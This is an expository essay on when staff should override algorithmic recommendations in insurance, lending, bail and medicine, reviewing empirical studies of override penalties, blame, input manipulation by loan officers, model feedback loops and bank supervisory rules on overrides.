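The penalty c applies to every override, but an employee may be more afraid of the ones that go badly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this fear mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* by assuming that a decision-maker suffers an extra loss when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The loss might come from an audit or public criticism. It might also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and can use the recommendation as the reference point for both.

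If this extra loss is d, the coordinator's threshold is:

p > (K + d) / (H + K + d)

With d at 40, the threshold is 38%, compared with 50% for a flat penalty of the same size. Even with d at 1,000, the threshold is 91%, so she still overrides when she is certain. This makes d less dangerous than c, and an employer worried about careless overrides would do better to review the ones that went wrong than to count them all. The review would need to judge the decision rather than the result, because when p is 40%, overriding is the right choice in this example, but 60% of such overrides will turn out to have been unnecessary.

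McLaughlin and Spiess also show how such a fear keeps employees from using what they know. In one of their examples, which fits a lender quite well, the algorithm measures one part of an applicant's risk and the underwriter assesses another. Each part is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the loan goes bad if they add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends a rejection when its part is above 0.5. If the underwriter regards a bad loan and a wrongful rejection as equally serious mistakes, she should approve the applicant when her own part is below 0.25, which means overriding a quarter of these recommendations. She will still be wrong about 12.5% of all the applicants the algorithm recommends rejecting.

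Now suppose a bad loan made against the algorithm's advice costs her three times as much as it costs the bank. She then overrides only an eighth of the recommended rejections. She approves fewer bad loans but turns away many more good applicants, and her error rate in these cases rises to 15.6%.

The algorithm is still useful here, because an underwriter with no recommendation would be wrong a quarter of the time. However, the paper proves that in some settings a fearful decision-maker does worse with any recommendation than with none. It suggests that designers withhold the recommendation in borderline cases, so that staff can use their own information without contradicting the algorithm.

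### Sharing the blame

A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. If being able to blame the software reduces the coordinator's loss from following a wrong recommendation by 40, the threshold is 20/80, or 25%, even with no penalty for overriding. Adding an override penalty c of 40 raises it to 60/80, or 75%.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this kind of effect among judges in Kentucky. After an arrest, a court officer would phone a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge whether a scoring tool rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as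 "flight risk".

The law didn't change how the tool calculated risk, but in about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, the rate of release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. If recommendations mattered only for the information they gave, judges who already knew the risk level should have decided as before.

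The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of that rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. It also increased lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though their scores could have given judges little new information.

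Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This fits the pattern, but Albright inferred it from judges' decisions and did not measure what they feared. Some judges may have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. On the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

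Judges also kept using their discretion after the law took effect, requiring money bail in more than half of low- and moderate-risk cases. An override that takes a few words on the phone seems to remain a real option, at least for a judge with no manager or adherence target.

### What staff think the evaluator wants

Monitoring can push people away from a model too. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) ran a field experiment in July 2025 with 450 freelancers hired to categorise images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator's ratings helped to decide who would be invited back at double pay. When workers knew that the evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's answer, their switching rate fell from 30.5% to 26.2% and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

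Almog had told the workers that the evaluator would judge them only on expected accuracy, but they still seem to have worried that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. The worry was reasonable, because when some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

So the effect of tracking overrides depends on what staff think the people tracking them prefer. If a manager has set an adherence target, that preference is obvious. In a hospital where doctors look down on colleagues who rely on software, a formal penalty for overriding it might partly offset the pressure from colleagues to do so.

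People under review may also change which mistakes they make. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied tennis umpires after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overturn their calls. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?*, the umpires' overall mistake rate dropped by 8%, but mistakes on close serves rose by 22.9% because umpires called "in" on more balls that had landed out. If an insurer or hospital tracks only one kind of error, its staff could similarly start making more of the other kind.

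These studies are good evidence that people respond to effort, blame and observation. They are weaker evidence of how much an adherence target would change a nurse's or an underwriter's decisions, because none of them varied a penalty for overriding a model at an insurer, lender or hospital.

### Changing the inputs instead

Employees who can't override a system's decision may be able to change the information it uses. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered each applicant's details, and the system produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected anyone with a rating worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could edit the details and ask for a new rating.

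They had a strong reason to do so. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least weekly. In January 2009 it tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left their sales targets unchanged.

Officers requested more ratings for applicants who had narrowly failed than for those who had narrowly passed. When the cut-off was 14, applicants with a first rating of 14, which passed, went through the system 2.09 times on average, while those with a 15, which failed, went through 3.23 times. After the cut-off moved to 11, the increase came between 11 (1.93 times) and 12 (2.76 times).

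In one case, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with €23,000 of debts. It scored 12, one notch too low to pass. The officer lowered the recorded debts to €10,000 and raised the recorded monthly income by €50, and the application passed. The officer then raised the recorded debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

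Some officers were presumably fixing honest mistakes, but that probably doesn't explain most of the extra attempts, because the resulting loans performed worse than others with the same final rating. Under the old cut-off, 12.15% of loans that ended up on a 14 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those that took one or two. Under the new cut-off, the figures for loans on an 11 were 10.11% and 7.83%. Away from the cut-off, where officers had less to gain, there was no significant difference. The published version of the research, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

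This partly supports limiting discretion, since the officers used what little they had to make worse loans. But their pay gave them little reason to make good ones. *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a bank that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Their rate of making loans rose by 31%, and the default rate rose by 28%. Banning overrides doesn't remove that kind of incentive.

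The ban also hid what staff were doing. The European bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application, and the researchers could see the earlier ones only because one little-used risk system had stored them. Officially, the bank had no overrides. Generous injury coding by an adjuster using Colossus would be just as hard to detect, even if she had a much better reason for it.

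### When compliance becomes data

Staff can distort the next version of a model by entering false inputs, but also by honestly following the current version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model feedback loop, in which the data used to train or check a model depends on decisions people made based on its earlier predictions.

Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 14 days in a nursing home and half need 20. A model trained on their full stays predicts the average, 17 days. If coordinators never extend a stay past the prediction, the first half leave on day 14 and the second half on day 17, so the recorded stays average 15.5 days. The insurer retrains the model on those records, and the next group of patients has to leave by day 15.5.

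| Version of the model | Prediction if staff never extend a stay | Prediction if staff extend half of the longer stays to 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| First retraining | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| Second retraining | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Third retraining | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Eventually | 14.0 | 16.0 |

If coordinators always comply, the prediction falls towards 14 days. By then everyone leaves on the predicted day and the model's predictions look perfect, although half of the patients needed six more days. If coordinators extend half of the longer stays, the prediction stops falling at 16 days, because the records still include some patients who stayed as long as they needed. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the insurer retrains only on the latest stays and that nobody wins an appeal.

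Doctors have described the same problem in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with failing lungs. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. After the hospital retrains the model, the predicted chance falls to 0%, and a doctor who wants to try ECMO has to argue against an even lower prediction.

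The usual accuracy checks may not catch this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still rank them by risk as well as before, or better. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that with treatment 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group would survive for six months, and that without it only 20% of the fast-growing group would. Withholding treatment from the fast-growing group, who would have benefited most, widens the gap in survival from 20 points to 40, so the model separates the two groups more clearly.

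Compliance can also make a good model look bad. If a sepsis alert leads clinicians to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore suggest recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. Where practical, they also suggest randomly assigning some hospitals or units to use the model and others not to, then comparing how patients do.

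A lender has little repayment data below its cut-off, because it can't observe whether the applicants it turns down would have repaid. Low-side overrides are among the few loans that could show whether the cut-off is too strict. They are an imperfect guide, because underwriters pick those applicants for their strengths, and others with the same score would probably do worse. Approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off would give the lender a fairer test, but it would also lead to some extra bad loans.

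## When staff override a model, are they right?

Penalising overrides does more harm when the overrides it prevents would have been good ones. How often staff are right to override a model varies a lot between jobs and between people. Bail judges and hiring managers mostly did worse when they departed from a model. Suppliers deciding how much credit to give their customers did better when they departed from one, but mainly with customers the model had little data on. Doctors are often right to dismiss a crude drug alert, but are less reliable at telling when a modern language model is wrong.

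### The outcome nobody sees

To judge an override, we need to know what would have happened if the employee had followed the model. When staff reject an applicant the model approved (a high-side override), the lender can't see whether the applicant would have repaid, so it has no direct way to tell whether the override was right. When staff approve an applicant the model rejected (a low-side override), the decision is easier to check, because the lender can see whether the borrower repaid and knows that following the model would have meant no loan. In health care, both kinds of override are hard to check. If a care coordinator extends a nursing-home stay and the patient recovers well, the patient might have recovered just as well at home.

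Simple comparisons between employees can also mislead. An underwriter who declines more applicants will usually have fewer defaults, even if she is no better than the model at choosing whom to decline. A fair test compares her with the model at the same approval rate.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids both problems in a study of bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, based on the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, and judges often overrode it. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, but defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released more people than others.

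Suppose the algorithm would release 75% of all defendants. Strict judges release only 80% of that group, and 12% of the people they release go on to miss court or get arrested. Lenient judges release 90% of the group, and the figure is 13%. Since the judges had similar defendants, we can extend the line to estimate what would happen if they released the whole group:

Estimated misconduct at 100% release = 14%

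A judge might also release 75% of defendants but choose some of them against the algorithm's advice. If 17% of the people she releases miss court or get arrested, her overrides have raised that rate by three percentage points from the algorithm's 14%. The researchers repeated this at different cut-offs to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, puts the number of judges at 62, so the successful group is only about six people, too few to say much about what makes someone good at overriding. Banning overrides would prevent the other judges'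 mistakes, but the court would also lose the improvements made by this group.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) compared managers at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw whether an applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group, but could hire anyone. Relying on the test increased the average time that new workers stayed by about 15%, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from NBER, the US research organisation that circulated the work. Managers who seemed to override the test more often than others with similar applicants made worse hires.

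That is evidence against the idea that the managers mostly made exceptions because they knew something useful. But the main measure was how long people stayed, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone who is good with customers and leaves after a year to someone who stays for three years but is rude to customers.

### Giving lenders a slider

A more direct test is to give some people discretion and withhold it from others. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, did this with 428 companies that sold to other businesses on credit and had almost 500,000 customers between them. The companies used a platform called Credit2B, where a neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit.

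At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider that let them move a customer's limit up or down from the recommended figure. The platform's instructions were to use it to apply their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation. Lenders could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, but many needed a senior manager's approval or had to stay within a set range of it. Moving the slider also changed the credit report that most lenders attached when submitting a loan for approval, so the report now matched their decision.

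The gap between the amounts lent and the model's recommendations grew by 18% more in the slider group than in the other group. The slider group's total lending didn't change. Its lenders made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved some credit from the safest customers to ones with lower scores.

Over the next two months, the share of credit that went from on time to late fell by 13% more in the slider group. In most adjustments, lenders changed the size of a loan rather than refusing it, so the researchers could usually see how a customer paid even after a cut to the limit. This avoids much of the problem of unseen outcomes.

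Almost all of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it on public companies or on private ones with a social media presence, probably because public sources gave the model enough information about these customers. A lender who had dealt with a small, obscure firm might have information that was unavailable to the model. One customer, for instance, promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start.

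Lenders with the slider did worse on late payment when many suppliers were competing for the customer. They may have accepted this to win business, since their orders grew by 68% more than the other group's. That difference seems too large to come from the slider alone, and it partly reflects customers' own projections. Still, an override that looks like a mistake judged by late payments alone may look sensible once sales are counted.

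This is the best evidence that discretion can improve lending, but it covers only two months and measures late payments rather than final losses. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so the results for those groups are less certain than the overall result. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

### Loan officers and newer models

A more recent case, from a Chinese lender to small businesses, reflects less well on staff. From 2021 the company let an AI model make every decision, but the model rejected so many applicants that the business couldn't grow as it wanted. In mid-2023 the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions, usually after a 30-minute online meeting with the applicant. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the loans that these officers approved in 2024, 60.9% of which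 the model had recommended rejecting.

On average, officers lent more than the model recommended, at a lower interest rate and for longer:

| | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Average profit per loan (yuan) | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

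The officers' changes raised profit on 52% of loans but lowered average profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the biggest losses were much larger than the biggest gains. After the researchers limited the effect of extreme values, the biggest loss was 27% of the amount lent and the biggest gain was 11%.

This doesn't show that the officers were wrong to approve applicants whom the model would have rejected. The model suggests an amount and interest rate even when it recommends rejection, and the main comparison uses the profit the company would have made on those terms, not the zero profit it would have made by refusing the loan. This comparison therefore mostly tests the officers' changes to the terms. It also assumes that borrowers would have repaid the same proportion of their loans at the model's higher interest rates, which may overstate the profit on the model's terms. The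 data cover only approved loans, so they can't show whether officers were right to reject applicants.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This casts doubt on the practice of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to an underwriter. An underwriter may be useful when the model lacks a relevant fact, but has no obvious advantage when the model already has the facts and the difficulty is that there are many to weigh.

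Other experiments suggest that people and models can do better together if staff can see the model's reasons. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian company that makes very small loans. W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025), from Lu's business school, gives the default rates when the evaluators and the AI had about 70 pieces of information on each applicant, including shopping and phone use:

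| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10.6% |
| AI alone | 5.2% |
| People who saw the AI's recommendation and its reasons | 3.1% |

People added nothing to the AI's performance when they had only the extra information or only the reasons. With both, they started to connect details they had overlooked and corrected some of the AI's errors. We can't tell from the default rates alone how many good applicants each method turned away. However, in a related experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025) also found that people and an algorithm together made better loan decisions than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that this collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without a significant rise in bad loans.

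Human reviewers may also notice risk that a model misses in the same file. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, a US online lender that picked some borrowers at random for human checks after its algorithm had priced their loans. Reviewers tended to raise the interest rate, and the size of the increase helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. A higher rate can make a loan harder to repay, but the paper attributes the result mainly to reviewers identifying riskier borrowers. Reviewers may also have raised some rates out of caution, which has little downside for them but is expensive for reliable borrowers.

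### Dismissed drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high, or that the drug interacts badly with another. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules that take little account of the patient. To find out whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert, researchers usually ask a pharmacist or physician to read the patient's records and compare the decision with agreed criteria.

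*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In most studies, more than 80% of overrides of drug-allergy alerts were appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Reviewers approved overrides of warnings about older patients much less often, between 14% and 57% of the time.

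Results for overrides of drug interaction alerts vary too much for any single figure to be useful. In one study of intensive care, reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate, while in another they judged 84% appropriate. Reviewers within a study generally agreed with one another, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts, patients and criteria. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* classed 158 of 496 overrides of interaction alerts, or 32%, as inappropriate. Doctors' most common reason for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, which justifies an override only if the monitoring is done properly.

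Five of the 23 studies checked whether patients were harmed, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. So although most overrides are justified, a hospital can't assume that they are harmless.

A high share of justified overrides may not show that doctors are exercising judgement. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts involving 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed. Only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. Doctors did not override 182 of the alerts, and at least 154 of those were irrelevant, so compliance was no better a sign of careful thought.

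According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make doctors override alerts out of habit and miss the warnings that could prevent harm. The obvious remedy is to remove the false alarms. Penalising overrides while most alerts are irrelevant would mainly make doctors change safe prescriptions.

### Doctors working with AI

Newer medical AI gives a prediction or diagnosis instead of applying a fixed rule, so a doctor has to decide how much weight to give it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists read cases with or without AI predictions, and with or without background information about the patient. The background information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions didn't.

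The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading. Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the scan, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction, each taken alone, make it four times as likely to be present as absent. If the two are based on different clues, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both are based on the same shadow, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who assumes independence will be too confident when the AI's prediction matches her own reading.

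Early trials of language models also found that adding a doctor didn't guarantee a better result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials by Goh and colleagues with GPT-4, released in 2023. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and didn't clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. These results are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar outcome. Doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors using the AI still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

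A trial with 46 physicians, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), measured how they responded when a language model disagreed with them. Help from the model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians rejected the model's advice 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong, and 35.7% of the time when the model was right and they were wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but misjudged it about a third of the time in both situations.

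Citations made a big difference:

| Model's advice | Physicians rejected it when it was wrong | Physicians rejected it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 92% | 66% |
| With a supporting citation | 35% | 23% |

Physicians seem to have trusted an answer more when it had a citation. This helped when the answer was right, but it also meant they accepted most of the wrong answers that had one. Explanations don't reliably prevent this. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation didn't remove the effect.

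The type of AI also matters. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a reasoning model with an agentic system, which can carry out a series of steps on its own. Physicians distrusted correct outputs in 37 cases with the reasoning model but only five with the agentic system. They trusted wrong outputs in 67 cases with the reasoning model and 49 with the agentic system. A hospital that switches to the agentic system could therefore see far fewer mistaken overrides while its doctors still accept many wrong outputs.

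### Why a better model makes overriding harder

An employee can become less useful as an overrider without getting any worse at her job. Suppose that each decision is a yes or a no, that a model is right with probability a, and that she overrides a share h of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. Then:

Share of overrides that are right = (1 − a)h / [(1 − a)h + af]

Suppose she is fairly discerning, and overrides 60% of wrong outputs but only 10% of right ones. For every 1,000 decisions:

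| Model's accuracy | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 87% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 88.5% |

Her overrides raise accuracy when the model is right 80% of the time and lower it when the model is right 90% of the time. They break even when the model's accuracy is h/(h + f), or about 86%. A study that found overrides helpful with a weak model may therefore be of little use in judging overrides of a stronger one, and results from older systems are probably too favourable to overriding if staff haven't changed their habits.

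Staff may well change how they use overrides when a model improves. An employee who learns of the improvement can override the model less often, and only in the clearest cases. The errors that remain might also be easier or harder to spot than the old ones.

Whether an override is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier nursing-home example, an early discharge was by far the worse mistake, so an override was worthwhile if it had more than a 17% chance of being right. By that standard, her overrides of the 95% accurate model would still do more good than harm, although about three-quarters of them would be wrong. In lending, a bad loan can wipe out the profit from many good ones, so the same reasoning supports high-side overrides more than low-side ones.

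### What good overrides have in common

The clearest reason to override a model is to correct an error in its inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports to investigate. A model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the most serious cases as "mandatory" investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. For more than a year, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, such as a zero where a family had a record. The scores were often only slightly off, but some were badly wrong.

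The data cover 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of the cases the system flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low and only 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had picked out families who needed help.

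They could do this because they had the phone call and the original records as well as the score. They had also learned the job before the model arrived. New staff who have always worked with a score might not catch as many errors. Even these experienced workers accepted most of the mistaken flags, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

Staff can also make good overrides when they have information the model lacks. At the Chinese lender, officers did better on loans where they had written longer comments or recorded facts such as a son's willingness to help with the interest. They did worse on more complex cases, where applicants came from industries they didn't know or had also borrowed elsewhere. These links were modest. The largest gain linked to such private information was about 0.9% of the amount lent, and the largest loss linked to complexity was about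 1.4%. An unusual case is a good candidate for an override only if the employee understands what is unusual about it.

Inconsistent reasons are another useful sign that a model may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that such inconsistencies prompted loan evaluators to disagree with the algorithm at the right time. Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons didn't override it much more often, but they chose their overrides better. Judging applicants differently from the algorithm led to more disagreement but did not alone improve decisions, and disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

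Private information can also make people's decisions worse. The less successful bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the successful judges did. The successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The two groups had similar amounts of experience, so a court couldn't have identified the better judges by seniority.

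Pressure from an employer can also make overrides worse. The Chinese loan officers made less profitable changes when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might have had a weekly target to meet. They also did worse with borrowers they had a personal connection to. In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly in officers' evaluations. After that, private information added more to profit, and personal connections and late Fridays reduced it by less. But complicated applications and tiredness reduced profit by more than before, perhaps because officers now had more to think about.

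## Why do banks limit overrides of credit scores?

In lending, supervisors worry about too many overrides as well as too few. Loan officers who often override the score may lend to people who can't repay, and may make exceptions for some applicants that they wouldn't make for others of a different race or sex. Frequent overrides also make it harder for a bank to tell whether its model works. Most lenders therefore allow overrides but restrict who can make them, for what reasons and how often.

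### What does a low-side override have to achieve?

Suppose a loan earns the bank $500 if the borrower repays and costs it $5,000 if she defaults. The bank breaks even on a group of borrowers when their default rate is:

500 / (500 + 5,000) = 9.1%

If profit is the bank's only concern, it should set the cut-off at the score where about 9% of applicants would default. People below the cut-off default more often on average, so an underwriter who approves some of them has to pick out the safer ones. If she approves 100 and 15 default, the bank loses money:

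85 × $500 − 15 × $5,000 = −$32,500

A loan officer may judge a borrower better than the credit score does if she knows something it leaves out. But where a score predicts losses well, the FDIC (2024) tells examiners to expect banks to override it "with considerable caution". The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off.

Overrides also distort the data that the bank uses to check its model, because underwriters pick applicants below the cut-off for their other strengths. Suppose the cut-off is 650, and 20% of applicants who score between 600 and 620 would default if approved, but only 8% of the few whom underwriters approve do. If the bank takes the 8% as typical and lowers its cut-off to 600, 20% of the applicants it approves in that band will default.

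Underwriters are sometimes right that the bank is taking too much risk, but raising the cut-off score is a better response than individual overrides. In its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the OCC described a score at which a bank had expected 60 good accounts for every bad one but was getting only 30. The model still ranked applicants correctly, but the risk at each score had roughly doubled. Underwriters could respond by declining more people above the cut-off, but this would be less consistent than raising it, because each underwriter would use her own judgement about whom to decline.

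### How lenders control overrides

Most applications for unsecured loans get an automatic decision, according to the OCC's *Retail Lending*, a handbook for examiners. For the rest, the system only recommends approval or refusal and passes the file to staff. An applicant whom the system declines automatically may never reach anyone who can override the decision.

For applications that staff review, a lender usually lists the acceptable reasons for an override, such as savings that the score doesn't count, and gives each a code. It may allow overrides based on new information but prohibit those based on what the OCC's bulletin called a "gut feeling". It may also require more senior approval for larger departures, such as a credit manager's signature for any loan to an applicant who scores more than 20 points below the cut-off.

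In its bulletin, the OCC told banks to set maximum override rates but didn't prescribe a number. A reasonable rate depends on the type of loan and on whether the score determines the decision or only informs it. The OCC and the FDIC accepted that overrides might rise when a bank introduced a new scoring system, until staff came to trust it.

The bank then has to track how the overridden loans perform, separately from the rest and by reason. This invented example shows why the reasons matter:

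| Reason for low-side override | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified savings | 120 | 7 | 5.8% |
| Long-standing customer | 90 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Underwriter's judgement | 60 | 11 | 18.3% |
| All low-side overrides | 270 | 26 | 9.6% |

If the bank breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%, overrides as a whole appear to lose money. But overrides made for the first two reasons have a combined default rate of only 7.1%, so the bank should keep allowing those and restrict overrides made for the third. Lowering the limit on the total number of overrides might block good ones as well as bad ones.

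FICO's rule of thumb is that low-side overrides should perform no worse than loans just above the cut-off. This can be too strict, because high-side overrides may have removed some of the riskiest applicants from the comparison group. Suppose 1,000 applicants score just above the cut-off and 80 of them, or 8%, would default. If underwriters decline 100, including 20 who would have defaulted, the other 900 have a default rate of 6.7%. Low-side overrides are then held to 6.7%, even though the bank's cut-off allowed for 8%.

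None of these controls will work well if the bank pays its staff mainly for the number of loans they make. Staff may then work around the controls, as the loan officers in the study by Berg and colleagues did when they edited applications to get them past the cut-off. The OCC's handbook treats a focus on loan production at the expense of quality as a red flag.

### What do supervisors require?

The most detailed international rules apply to banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Such a bank might grade borrowers from 1 to 10 and assign each grade a probability of default. An officer who moves a borrower from grade 6 to grade 5 makes the loan look safer and may let the bank hold less capital, even if she would have made the loan anyway.

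The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, requires these banks to define when human judgement may override a rating, identify who can approve the override and track the results of overrides separately. SAMA's *Overrides* (2006), a rule from Saudi Arabia's central bank that no longer applies, set similar requirements and also required banks to monitor cases where staff altered an input or excluded a variable from a model. Done properly, this monitoring would catch loan officers who repeatedly changed an applicant's recorded debts.

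The EU made the Basel requirements law in its Capital Requirements Regulation. Under Article 172, a bank must document each override and the person responsible for it. It must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person. Article 174 requires banks to combine their statistical models with human judgement and to take account of relevant information that the models leave out.

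The EU requires banks to keep the kind of records on individual employees that the U.S. Senate's bill on clinical software would restrict. But an individual's results can easily be misleading. Suppose an underwriter overrides the credit score to approve 20 loans, each with an 8% chance of default. There is about a 7% chance that four or more will default through bad luck alone. In a team of 30 equally good underwriters who each approve 20 such loans, a manager should expect about two to have a default rate of 20% or more.

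Some supervisors go further than the Basel standard. *Input and Output Overrides*, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires limits on the frequency and size of overrides. It also requires a bank to recalibrate or replace a model that staff override often and by large amounts.

US supervisors have moved towards less detailed guidance. The OCC (2011) had told banks to record the reasons for overrides and analyse how the overrides performed. It regarded overrides as a sign that a model had limitations or wasn't working as intended. It said a model often needed to be revised or rebuilt if the override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved the results. The Federal Reserve issued the same guidance, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

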